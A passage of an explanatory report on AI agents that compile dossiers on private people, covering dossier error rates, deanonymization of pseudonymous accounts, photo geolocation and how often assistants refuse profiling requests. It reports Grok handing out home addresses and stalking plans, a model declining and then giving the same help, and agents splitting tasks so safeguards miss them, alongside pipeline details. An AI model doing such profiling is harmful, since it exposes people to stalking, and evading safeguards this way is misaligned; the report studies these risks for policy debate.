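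The team also tested whether false information would mislead the agent. One volunteer planted an invented girlfriend in the acknowledgements of a paper, a wrong birth year and home town on a social platform, and slightly altered internship dates on LinkedIn. The agent compared these with its other sources and wrote in the dossier that the subject was engaging in deliberate, mild obfuscation. Anyone reading that note would know that the subject had something to protect. 爱范儿 reports that only the invented girlfriend had any effect, using up an extra 5% of the agent's budget. The test involved one volunteer and a handful of small lies, so more thorough deception might work better.

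The questionnaire ended with a question about whether AI assistants should do this kind of work. Of those who answered, 42% thought assistants should usually refuse, and 14% thought they should usually help.

### Three false claims in a hundred

Almost 97% of the readers found at least one mistake in their dossier. In a closer check of 20 volunteers' dossiers, about 3% of the claims were false and about another 2% could not be confirmed or refuted.

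Both figures can be true because the dossiers are so long. If a document contains $n$ claims, and each has the same independent chance $p$ of being false, then the chance that it contains no false claims at all is

$$P(\text{no false claims}) = (1-p)^n$$

If a dossier makes one checkable claim every 50 words, which is probably a low estimate, 12,800 words contain 256 claims. At a 3% error rate, about eight of them are false, and if errors are independent, the chance of a dossier having none is around 1 in 2,400. Yet about three of the 89 readers reported no mistakes. Errors may be concentrated in some dossiers, or those three readers may have missed a few in a document that takes most of an hour to read.

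Most of the eight false claims in a dossier would do little damage. One dossier listed a family's cat, which had a Facebook account, as the volunteer's sister. But another wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating professional achievements, an accusation the volunteer said could end a career. 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false claims assessed could have caused serious harm. At eight false claims per dossier, that comes to about one such claim for each person profiled.

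The most damaging findings in a dossier often depend on several claims, which makes them less reliable than the average claim. For example, showing that two relationships overlapped can take up to four dates. If each date is right 97% of the time, all four are right only 89% of the time, so a finding of infidelity could rest on a wrong date in about one case in nine. The error rate may well be higher, since an inferred date is likely to be less reliable than a job title copied from a staff page.

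The false claims appear among about 240 true ones and are written just as confidently. Each true claim that a reader recognises makes the rest more believable. One false claim mistakes a cat for a sister, and an employer who received such a dossier from a stranger would have no reason to suspect the error.

An investigator who spent two minutes checking each of the 256 claims would need eight and a half hours and cost about $610, six times the price of the dossier. The checked dossier would cost roughly $710, against $2,160 for one compiled by hand, so the agent's cost advantage would shrink from 22 times to about three. Journalists and due-diligence firms have to pay for that check because they answer for what they publish or report. Someone who wants to frighten or humiliate the target can skip it and keep the full saving, since a false accusation can serve that purpose as well as a true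 one.

### How much depends on the model?

Paleka and colleagues want AI companies to test for this ability before releasing a model, as they already do for hacking, according to 爱范儿. Three months earlier, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published a test of a related skill in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). It used intelligence analysts rather than detectives as its reference point. These analysts search social media accounts to find persons of interest, and Anthropic wanted to know which models could do the same.

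A language model wrote the test material, which consisted of posts and messages by fictional people in fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata, in the style of WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook. Of the 200 tasks, 68 were easy, 68 medium and 64 hard. The hard ones were noisier, and their characters took more care to keep their accounts separate. In each task, a model had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person, then sort the people into targets, close associates of targets, and bystanders.

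Anthropic scored both jobs with a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of the identifications made that are correct) with recall (the share of the possible identifications that the model made correctly):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose ten pairs of accounts each belong to one person. A model that names eight pairs and gets six right has a precision of 75%, a recall of 60% and an F1 of 67%. A model that names 100 pairs, including all ten correct ones, has perfect recall but a precision of only 10%. The ordinary average of those two figures is 55%, while F1 is 18%. The lower score is appropriate here because each wrong link attributes one person's words to someone else.

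Claude Mythos Preview was the best at linking accounts at every level of difficulty. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, did about as well as the leading models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones. The models differed less in how well they sorted people. Mythos Preview again came first, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 came last. Kimi K3 was in the middle, alongside two of Anthropic's stronger models, Mythos 5 and Opus 5.

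No people took the test, so the models' advantage in speed is clearer than any advantage in skill. A typical task contained 37,000 words, which Anthropic estimates would take an analyst two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview read a task of that size and delivered its full assessment in about 11 minutes.

The invented posts were repetitive and stilted, so Anthropic treats the scores as a rough comparison between models, not a forecast of their performance on real accounts. The models also received all the material at the start, whereas a dossier agent has to find it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, since it sells closed models that compete with Kimi K3 and argues in the same article for the kind of safeguards that only the operator of a closed model can enforce. But its own models came both first and last, so the result isn't especially favorable to them.

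Kimi K3's scores matter because anyone with the hardware can run it without any company seeing the requests. It fell behind mainly when characters were good at covering their tracks, which most people don't try to do. Marta has taken some precautions by moving to another city and changing her number. Her sister, her running club and her bank have not, and a model that can manage only the easy and medium tasks might find her through them.

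## Can agents identify people from pseudonymous posts or photographs?

The agents described so far mostly started from a name. Suppose Marta also writes on a forum for people who have left violent partners, under a username she uses nowhere else. A stranger who dislikes her posts might want to know who wrote them, and her former partner might want to find the account. Both need deanonymization, which means linking a pseudonymous account or record to a real identity. Lermen and colleagues divide it into first profiling the unknown writer from the posts and then matching that profile to a known person.

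### What posts give away

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) showed that language models can infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary text, which is much of the first step in identifying a pseudonymous author. The models rely on clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, so they mainly reduce the cost of the work.

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system that automates profiling from start to finish. Its four agents have roles borrowed from police offender profiling. The Retriever collects a user's posts in batches of ten. The Extractor infers facts from them and records the evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5. The Summarizer merges these facts into the profile and removes contradictions, and the Strategist decides what to do next. AutoProfiler records any personal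 detail it finds, rather than looking for a fixed list of attributes as Staab and colleagues had done.

AutoProfiler inferred an average of 86 attributes for each of 250 very active Reddit users. In one example modelled on real posts, a man wonders whether he would fit into a small sports car, which hints at his height. Fewer than 5% of the users had disclosed an explicit identifier. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of the inferences and agreed with every one that had a confidence score of 4 or 5. So human readers would draw the same conclusions from the posts, but nobody asked the users whether those conclusions were true.

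Accuracy can be measured more reliably on a set of 300 invented users, whose attributes are known. With GPT-4, AutoProfiler got 88% of locations, 95% of occupations and 81% of ages right. Staab and colleagues' method got 80%, 74% and 69% with the same model. In a test on Twitter accounts, AutoProfiler took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59 per user. Du and colleagues estimate that the same work would take a person an hour.

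For ethical reasons, the researchers did not automate the matching of Reddit profiles to real people, but they tried it by hand for the ten users whose profiles looked most identifying. LinkedIn's search filters narrowed the candidates to fewer than five for each user. For one user, location, occupation, education and gender left only one person. That user had also written about a family trauma, which the match linked to a real name. Because the ten users were hand-picked, these results can't show how often matching would work. The other profiles suggest that many people protect themselves to some extent, since users who wrote about sensitive matters tended to give fewer identifying details.

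### From a profile to a name

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews with professionals about how they use AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. An agent then searched the web for publications that matched each description. It found the right work for six of them, as far as Li could tell by comparing the transcripts with the publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

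Some of the six works were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have only one author, while a paper with several authors only narrows the possibilities to that group. Some interviewees had reason to care about being identified, because they had admitted to weak technical skills or criticised colleagues. Anthropic replied to Li that participants had consented to the release of their transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

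Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct. The other two conflicted with the interview transcripts. For the remaining 22, the agent refused or gave no name. Nobody outside the project knows who the scientists are, so these counts also rest on the researchers' judgment.

To get answers they could check, the researchers found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, personal web addresses and account names, but kept employers, places and hobbies. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Its recall was 67% (226 of 338 people) and its precision was 90% (226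 of 251 names). Each attempt cost $1 to $4, which works out to between $1.50 and $6 per correct name.

The results depended heavily on what people wrote about. The agent identified 13 of 25 academics on Reddit, with 72% precision, but only 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice there. Many of the career posts covered general software topics and never mentioned an employer or a project.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested newer models on a larger group of 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. Wen and Li had a language model write an invented interview with each person, based on the person's public web pages. They then removed the direct identifiers and blocked search results from that forum. The five best of 15 model configurations each correctly named 47% to 48% of the people, and two of the five used open-weight models.

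Wen and Li also found that the six strongest configurations were right 89% to 97% of the time when they marked a name as high-confidence. An operator could therefore use the confidence ratings to discard weaker guesses without checking them. The models confidently and correctly named an average of 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A professor's university, field and publications are all indexed and together usually fit one person, while an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast.

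### Matching accounts in bulk

An agent searching the open web depends on a search engine that outsiders can't inspect. To measure what the language model contributes, Lermen and colleagues also built a system that searches a fixed pool of accounts. They gave it 987 LinkedIn profiles and asked it to find the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News users. Marta's former partner would also start with a known person and search for an unknown account.

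The system works in four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model turns each user's posts into a short biography.
2. **Search.** Another model converts each biography into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system picks the 100 accounts whose embeddings are closest to the target's.
3. **Reason.** A cheap model chooses the most likely of the 100 or rejects them all. If it chooses one, a stronger model compares that account with the target in detail.
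4. **Calibrate.** The stronger model gives its confidence in the match, and the attacker sets a threshold below which the system makes no guess. A higher threshold generally gives better precision and lower recall.

For comparison, the researchers adapted a well-known 2008 attack, in which Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. The attack needs data in neat categories, so they gave it 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages.

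| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All stages, with less reasoning | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| All stages, with more reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the older attack would identify one of the 987 people, while the full system would identify about 445 (45.1%) and make four or five mistakes. Most of that gain comes from the reasoning stage, because the search stage often places the right account among the closest 100 without ranking it first. The 45.1% may be too high. Lermen and colleagues give 33.0% for what appears to be the same test when they discuss larger pools, and they don't explain the difference.

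For two more tests, researchers split Reddit accounts in half so that they knew which halves belonged together. In one test, the system was given only opinions about films, taken from a large film forum and several smaller ones. At 90% precision, it matched 3% of the users who had mentioned one film in both the large forum and the smaller ones, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

The other test split each account's history by date, leaving out a year in the middle so that the same events wouldn't appear in both halves. The system matched 67% of 5,000 users at 90% precision, from a pool of 10,000. A model ranked the proposed matches by plausibility, comparing them two at a time. This method needs a large batch of targets, so it would help someone unmasking a whole forum but not someone looking only for Marta.

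### When most targets have no match

In all these tests, every target had an account in the pool. In practice, most people on LinkedIn have never posted on Hacker News, and an attacker who searches for them there can only be wrong or stay silent. Lermen and colleagues use $\pi$ for the share of targets who do have a match, and calculate precision as

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi (r + m) + (1 - \pi) f}$$

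Recall, $r$, also called the true positive rate, is the share of targets with a match for whom the attacker picks the right account. The false match rate, $m$, is the share of those targets for whom the attacker picks the wrong account. The false positive identification rate, $f$, is the share of targets without a match for whom the attacker picks an account. The formula divides correct guesses by all guesses.

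Suppose an attacker has 10,000 targets, a true positive rate of 0.40, and a rate of 0.02 for both types of error. The table shows what happens as matches become rarer. In the last row, the attacker uses a stricter threshold.

| Share with a match ($\pi$) | Correct guesses | Wrong guesses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 200 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 400 | 200 | 67% |
| 0.01 | 40 | 200 | 17% |
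| 0.01, stricter threshold | 20 | 2 | 91% |

Both error rates are the same across the first three rows, so the attacker makes 200 wrong guesses in each. Precision drops sharply because there are fewer correct guesses. At $\pi$ = 0.01, five out of six accusations would be against the wrong person.

A cautious attacker responds by guessing less often. The last row assumes that the stricter threshold halves the true positive rate to 0.20 and cuts both error rates a hundredfold, to 0.0002. The attacker then misses half the people found before but can trust nearly every remaining match. Whether a real system can reduce errors so much more than correct matches depends on how well its confidence scores separate right matches from wrong ones.

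Lermen and colleagues report that their system can identify pseudonymous users. They calculate that it would still find 9% of matchable users at 90% precision when only one target in 10,000 has a match, but the evidence for this is thin. By their formula, that precision requires the system to falsely identify only about one in a million of the targets without a match, and they tested 5,000 such targets. The result therefore means that the system made no false identifications among those 5,000 at the strictest setting. By the usual statistical rule, zero errors in 5,000 tries is compatible with a true error rate of up to six in 10,000, which would put precision below 2%. The claim could still be right, but testing it properly would take millions of targets.

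Their extrapolation to a pool of a million accounts has better support. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell by about nine percentage points each time the pool grew tenfold. The measured points lie close to a line, which gives 45% recall at a million accounts, about 11 times the largest pool they tested. The same method gives 35% for the Reddit accounts split by date, but they call that estimate coarse. It uses three pool sizes and extrapolates to a hundred times the largest. Both estimates assume that every target has an account in the pool. They never varied pool size and the share of targets with a matching account together, so nobody knows how the system would perform with a million accounts if most targets were absent.

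Marta's former partner faces an easier problem than someone matching whole populations. He may have a good idea which forum she would use, so the chance that she has an account there could be high. He also doesn't need 90% precision, because if the system gave him five candidates, he could read their posts and recognise events from his life with her.

### People who weren't hiding

The Hacker News users in these tests had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. People who do that have little reason to be careful in their posts, and may mention an employer or home town that someone in hiding would leave out. Removing the link afterwards doesn't make the posts more guarded. Lermen and colleagues accept that the edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts and that the recall they report may be too high.

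They reply that the rate of wrong guesses should still hold for average users, because a well-calibrated attacker would abstain more often rather than guess wrongly more often. They also point to the split Reddit accounts, whose owners had not linked themselves to anything. But two halves of one account are probably more alike than a person's main account and a secret one.

The reply is reasonable about error rates, but it doesn't show that precision would hold up. If careful users cut the true positive rate in the first row of the table from 0.40 to 0.10 and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 91% to 71%, because the attacker would make as many wrong guesses as before but only a quarter as many correct ones. To get back to 91%, the attacker would have to raise the threshold and miss still more of the people who could be found.

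Anthropic's real interviews give some idea of how large the gap might be. Wen and Li ran an agent on all 1,250 interviews and accepted a match only if the same name appeared in at least three of four runs. This produced matches for 43 people, or 3.4%, compared with 47% to 48% for the best models on the invented interviews about people with a public presence. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) applied Li's method to the same interviews and kept 53. It also counted cases where the evidence pointed to a small group, such as a paper's authors.

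The comparison is imperfect because the agent that searched for the real interviewees mostly used a small model, the rule about repeated runs discarded some matches that may have been right, and nobody can confirm the 43. Even so, an ordinary professional who talks about work in general terms seems to be far harder to identify than the people in the benchmarks.

Models may also recognise people from their training data. Three open-weight models in Wen and Li's tests correctly named 15% to 28% of the people without searching the web. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models were trained on Hacker News and Reddit posts, but they note that extra reasoning improved their results, which memory alone wouldn't explain. Deleting an old page doesn't remove what a downloaded model has already learned from it.

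### Where was this picture taken?

To test how well AI models can tell where a photo was taken, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, took 500 photos with iPhones in six parts of California. They staged selfies, pictures of homes, and scenes where a reflection revealed the surroundings. They asked 13 models where each picture was taken and compared the answers with those of 268 people who could search the internet but had little experience of locating photos.

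A guess counted as precise if it fell within 564 metres, the distance at which California law treats location data as sensitive. The table shows first guesses. The middle column counts unanswered photos as failures, and the last column includes only photos that got a usable answer.

| Who guessed | Photos answered | Located within 564 m | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without experience | 99% | 6.0% | 37 km |
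| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 19.7% | 4.6 km |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 17.4% | 4.4 km |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open-weight) | 89% | 7.5% | 31 km |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 6.0% | 0.4 km |

The best models placed about one photo in five within a short walk of the right spot, three times as many as the human participants did. GPT-4o rarely answered, but it was usually close when it did. The models used architecture, plants, light, number plates, street signs and bins. The share of first guesses that were precise was about 11 percentage points lower for photos of homes than for photos of people in public places. California is heavily photographed, so the results may be better than they would be in a small town elsewhere.

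How accurately models can locate a photograph varies a good deal with the kind of picture. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed et al., 2025) tested 25 models on four sets of images. The models did poorly on generic street scenes but reached 61% accuracy on images that resembled social media posts. *AI Knows Where You Are* (Wang, Shao and Kim, 2025) found, in tests on Korean street views, that revealing captions substantially improved the guesses, and that the information supplied with a picture mattered more than the size of the model. A dossier agent usually has such information already. If it knows which city Marta lives in, it only has to find the tower within that city.

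*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in four of five standard benchmarks for locating photos. In each of those four, between 56% and 98% of the test photos came from people whose other photos were in the reference data, which specialised location software learns from or searches. The software could therefore do well by recognising the photographer's camera and habits instead of the place.

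Removing the overlap between a street-view benchmark's test photos and the reference data reduced the leading specialised method's accuracy at naming the right country from 73% to 47%. Its accuracy hardly changed in a control that had equally reduced data but kept the overlap. General-purpose models don't use the reference data, so their scores did not change, and they then ranked highest. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right country for 66% of the street views and placed 24% of a set of Flickr photos within one kilometre, compared with 58% and 17% for GPT-6.1 Sol. An ordinary commercial model is now better than specialised software at locating a photo by someone whose other pictures aren't in a database.

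For 568 of the Flickr photos, the closest match in the database was another picture by the same person. A simple search placed 78% of these photos within a kilometre of where they were taken. That fell to 5% when Jiang and colleagues replaced those matches with the closest pictures by other people. The overlap is a flaw in the benchmark, but it also means that someone who once shared photos with their locations attached may have made their later, unlabelled photos easier to place.

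GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes 500 geolocation trials that the investigative group Bellingcat ran in June 2025. One ChatGPT model did best, but Google Lens, an ordinary image-search tool, beat most of the other chatbots. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* reports a separate experiment in which models were better at working out where a picture was taken than when or by whom. A wrong location often led to a wrong date and photographer. In a dossier, such an error could place someone in a city they had never visited and lead to a false timeline of the trip.

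### Faces

Marta's face could connect her pictures even if none of them carried her name. Facial-search services find other pictures of the same face on the web, and an agent could read the pages where those pictures appear. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often this combination identifies the right private person.

The closest research covers parts of the problem. Face-recognition software turns each picture into a template, a list of numbers that it can compare with other templates but people cannot search in words. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) presents a single mathematical conversion that lets people search a collection of templates by written description, almost as accurately as a general-purpose image model searches its own data. Someone with such a collection could then look for a person without a photo of them. However, the test concerns finding faces that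 fit a description, and many people may fit the same one.

Some chatbots have declined to compare faces. *Human Re-ID Meets LVLMs* (2025) reproduces replies in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to judge whether two images showed the same person. A facial-search service does the comparison itself, so these refusals don't affect it.

Any future measurement will have to account for the share of targets who have pictures in the service's index. If a person has none, every face the service returns belongs to somebody else, and an agent that accepts the closest lookalike will write a dossier about a stranger. Marta's running club may have already put her in the index by publishing photos of its Tuesday races.

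## Do AI assistants refuse to profile a private person?

In the tests described so far, the models mostly did what researchers asked. Companies that sell AI assistants train them to decline some requests, and a refusal could prevent a dossier from being compiled. For requests to profile a person, researchers have measured refusal rates (the share of requests a model declines) from 0% to 100%, and one model came close to both extremes.

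### Asking for an address

The simplest test is to ask an assistant where a named person lives. The technology news site Futurism tried this with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and Harrison Dupré reported the results in December 2025 in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*. The journalists gave the free web version the names of 33 people who weren't public figures, sometimes adding only the word "address".

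Ten of the 33 queries returned the person's current home address. Seven returned an old home address, and four a correct work address. In a dozen cases Grok gave details of somebody else, often in a list of people with similar names. It flatly refused once. (The counts add up to 34, so at least one answer belongs to two groups.)

Grok often added unrequested details, such as phone numbers, email addresses, and relatives and their addresses, so a query of two or three words could produce the start of a dossier. Sherman points out that some of the addresses in Futurism's screenshots were credited to a data broker. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents now lists the disclosures under the title *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025).

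Futurism tested only 33 names and didn't explain how it chose them, so the 30% success rate is only a rough guide to how often Grok would have found other people. The near absence of refusals is a much clearer result. Wrong answers can also cause harm, because a stalker who trusts one may turn up at a stranger's door.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined when the journalists gave them similarly simple prompts. In January 2026, Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI whether they could provide someone's home address, and all four declined. This test was easy to pass because Sherman hadn't named anyone, so there was no address to find.

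Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else a person might look. Gemini named several people-search sites and explained which public registers contain addresses. ChatGPT described the same kinds of source with more warnings. It named no people-search sites at first, but listed ten when Sherman asked for the top ten. Sherman accepts that anyone could learn this from a search engine, but still finds the answers troubling because so many people turn to chatbots for easy instructions.

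In a second round of tests, reported in Harrison Dupré's *Elon Musk’s Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking*, Grok gave a detailed plan when asked how a stalker would pursue a former partner. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI declined, and in some cases suggested mental health care. The journalists also tried innocent-sounding requests, such as wanting to "surprise" a classmate. Grok helped again, and the other assistants still resisted. Those assistants can evidently detect some warning signs that the user hasn't stated, at least when the request is about getting physically close to someone.

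In one of these tests, Grok said it couldn't help the user meet an athlete at his private home, then gave information about the house and suggested other places to run into him. A test that counts refusals could score that answer as a success.

### One model, two refusal rates

Chen and colleagues measured refusals more systematically. They asked a range of models to profile the 30 consenting computer scientists from their main test, first without web access, then with increasingly capable search tools. One of these tools was deep research, a product feature in which an assistant searches at length and writes a report. The researchers also recorded how often models refused inside IcebergExplorer, their own agent. A dash means the study gives no result for that combination.

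| Model | No web search | Web search | Search and reasoning | Deep research | Inside IcebergExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | – | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% | – | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | – | – | – | – | 3% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek (V3, or R1 for reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | – |

Perplexity, an AI search service, refused nobody either, with ordinary search or with deep research. Meta AI's deep research feature also refused nobody.

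With 30 people, each refusal adds about three percentage points, and a score of 0% could reflect a true refusal rate as high as about 10%. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

Giving Qwen3 Coder web search cut its refusal rate from 97% to zero. Chen and colleagues take zero refusal rates like this one as evidence that commercial models lack a safeguard for privacy-sensitive requests. But many of the refusals without search may have had little to do with privacy. A model without search access may decline because it has no information about the person, a reason that no longer applies once it can search.

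Zero refusals doesn't necessarily mean the models failed. The researchers asked about academics, identified by name and university, and many people look up academics before inviting them to speak or applying to work with them. Nothing in such a request suggests harassment. The results show that asking for a profile wasn't enough to trigger a refusal, but not how the models would have responded to an openly hostile request.

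Google's deep research product, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused all 30 requests, while the same model inside IcebergExplorer refused one. Gemini refused none of the requests when it had ordinary search and reasoning, with no agent to split up the task. The refusals therefore probably came from a safeguard specific to the deep research product, such as a filter or a set of instructions Google placed around the model. IcebergExplorer may also have reduced refusals by splitting the work into small jobs, so that the model never received a plain request to profile someone.

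A product safeguard of this kind works only inside the product. Developers also sell access to their models through an API, which lets other people's software send requests directly to the model. An agent built this way is still subject to any refusals trained into the model and any checks the developer runs on API traffic, but not to the instructions written for the consumer app.

GPT-4o's refusal rate moved in the opposite direction, from zero with search to 30% inside the agent. An agent splits the task into many separate requests for each person, which can hide the task's purpose but also gives an unpredictable model more chances to refuse. If a model refused 0.6% of requests at random and the agent sent 60 per person, about 30% of runs would include at least one refusal.

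Chen and colleagues then tried to add a safeguard by writing a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request) that told the models to refuse privacy-related tasks. They tested it on four models at four stages of IcebergExplorer's work: scoring search results, extracting passages, updating the record and drawing conclusions. The prompt blocked nothing in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and stage. The exception was GPT-4o, which it stopped in about 7% of attempts to draw conclusions. That figure may be too high, because the researchers also counted garbled output as a successful defence.

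The models mostly failed to recognise that the instruction applied, rather than ignoring it. A request to extract the passages of a web page that concern a named person looks like clerical work. A model given the whole plan might recognise that it was compiling a dossier, but at each stage it is given only a fragment. The researchers tested only one wording, so a better prompt might have more effect.

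Lin and colleagues found the same gap between products and custom agents in February 2026. They asked Claude and ChatGPT Deep Research to profile people who had agreed to it, and told the assistants about the consent. The assistants still often refused, while the team's own pipeline, running on Qwen models, produced full reports. Lin and colleagues don't give the number of refusals, so their result can't be compared directly with the zeros in the table. But it suggests that some assistants had become more cautious than those Chen and colleagues tested, or that Lin and colleagues' prompts sounded more like doxxing.

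### What the developers measure

Developers publish safety test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, in September. The figures here describe Fable 5.1, the immediate predecessor of Fable 5.2, which followed on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

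In one test, Anthropic sends single requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy. Some requests are clearly harmful, and others merely touch on a sensitive subject. Anthropic runs the test through the API with no system prompt, and again on claude.ai, its consumer site, whose system prompt includes safety instructions.

| Model | Harmful requests answered harmlessly, API | Same, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, API | Same, claude.ai |
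|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.7% | 99.5% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.3% | 98.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 99.2% | 0.6% | 1.5% |

Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to about one in 19 harmful requests through the API and roughly one in 210 on claude.ai. The system prompt on claude.ai made a large difference, whereas the one Chen and colleagues wrote did almost nothing. This is probably because Anthropic's test requests are obviously harmful, so the model can identify when the instructions apply. The operator of a dossier agent would use the API and write the system prompt, so the API figure is more relevant.

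These figures are averages over subjects as different as drugs and violent extremism, so they aren't refusal rates for profiling. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 scored below Opus 5 mostly because of questions about illegal substances. On those questions, the model typically failed the way Grok did when asked about the athlete, by declining the explicit request and then giving related practical details. Anthropic grades strictly and ran these tests without some of the protections it adds in public use, such as automated monitoring.

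Another test comes closer to profiling. Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and a second Claude model plays that user, gradually steering the conversation towards something harmful. The model under test passes a conversation only if it behaves appropriately throughout. In one area, tracking and surveillance, Mythos 5.1 did worse through the API than its predecessor, Mythos 5. The claude.ai system prompt helped to close such gaps.

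Anthropic's reviewers also read the conversations and found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. In a separate audit, it was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. These weaknesses weren't specific to profiling, but they would matter a good deal for it, partly because anyone can claim to be a licensed investigator or to have the subject's consent.

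A newer set of conversations, on influence operations, includes users who want to profile dissidents and activists. Partial help counts as harmful in this set, even if the model stops before finishing. This rule is sensible for dossiers because an incomplete one may already include the person's address. Anthropic reports in the Sonnet 5 card that it updated the tracking and surveillance conversations to keep up with new tactics, and that the model tended to question a request's purpose earlier than previous models did.

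In 2025, OpenAI reported how ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could use a browser and other tools, handled requests about personal data. On standard tests, it avoided unsafe responses 99.6% of the time in one personal-data category and 98.8% in another. On a harder set, it did so 93.2% of the time. OpenAI builds such sets from the kinds of conversation that its existing models handle badly, so the result on the harder set doesn't show how often the agent fails for ordinary users.

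OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also uses hard conversations of this kind and reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety test while refusing fewer harmless requests. Some of the tests cover agents, and in those OpenAI judges the model's actions as well as its final reply, so a model that compiles someone's movements and then refuses would presumably fail.

In other conversations in the Astra tests, a harmful aim becomes clear only from the whole exchange. OpenAI describes conversations of this kind about self-harm and violence. The same pattern applies to stalking, where a question about someone's gym and another about their working hours may each look harmless. The model needs to see both questions to notice the aim, but an operator's agent may send each one separately.

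xAI's documents left a gap between what the company prohibited and what it told Grok's filters to block. According to Harrison Dupré, Grok's model card at the time of the address test described filters for classes of harmful requests, but didn't list stalking or requests for personal information among them. The terms of service did forbid users to violate a person's privacy. A rule in the terms lets xAI act against a user afterwards, but it does nothing to keep the address off the screen.

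### The same request from different people

A request to find everything public about Marta could come from her former partner, from Marta herself, or from a reporter investigating her bank. The words may be identical, and any reason the user gives may be false.

The assistant's developer has to choose a policy for all of them. Let $p$ be the probability that such a request comes from someone who means harm, $H$ the harm that an answer would add in that case, and $C$ the cost of refusing someone with a good reason to ask. Refusing does less damage on average when

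$$p \times H > (1 - p) \times C$$

If one request in 200 is malicious, $p$ is 0.005. If the harm is 1,000 times that of a mistaken refusal, the left side is 5$C$ and the right side about 1$C$, so the assistant should refuse even though 199 of every 200 people asking are innocent. If the harm is only 100 times as great, the left side falls to 0.5$C$, and the assistant should answer. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure $p$, but the formula shows which disagreements matter.

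One is about how much harm an answer adds. $H$ includes only the harm that wouldn't have happened without the assistant. If a stalker can buy the same address for a dollar, refusing to supply it prevents less harm than it seems to. Harrison Dupré considers this defence of Grok and replies that people-search sites are crowded and hard to read, whereas Grok quickly combined their entries with social media profiles, workplace websites and school records, and on this view the combining is the dangerous part.

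That reply gives developers a stronger case for refusing to compile a full profile of a private person than for refusing to explain what a people-search site is. Anyone can find out in a minute that property registers contain addresses, so an assistant that explains this adds little. But few stalkers would spend the roughly 30 hours that Paleka and colleagues' volunteers thought a dossier would take by hand, so an assistant that compiles one helps them a great deal.

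The better the profile an assistant could compile, the more people also lose when it refuses. Three quarters of the volunteers in the second study by Chen and colleagues found information that someone had published without their consent. The researchers used the agent's evidence to help volunteers file requests for erasure, and got source pages and later copies taken down. Without the profile, the volunteers wouldn't have known what to ask for. An assistant that refuses every request for a profile would have denied them this help, just as the assistants in Lin and colleagues' test refused to profile people who had agreed to it.

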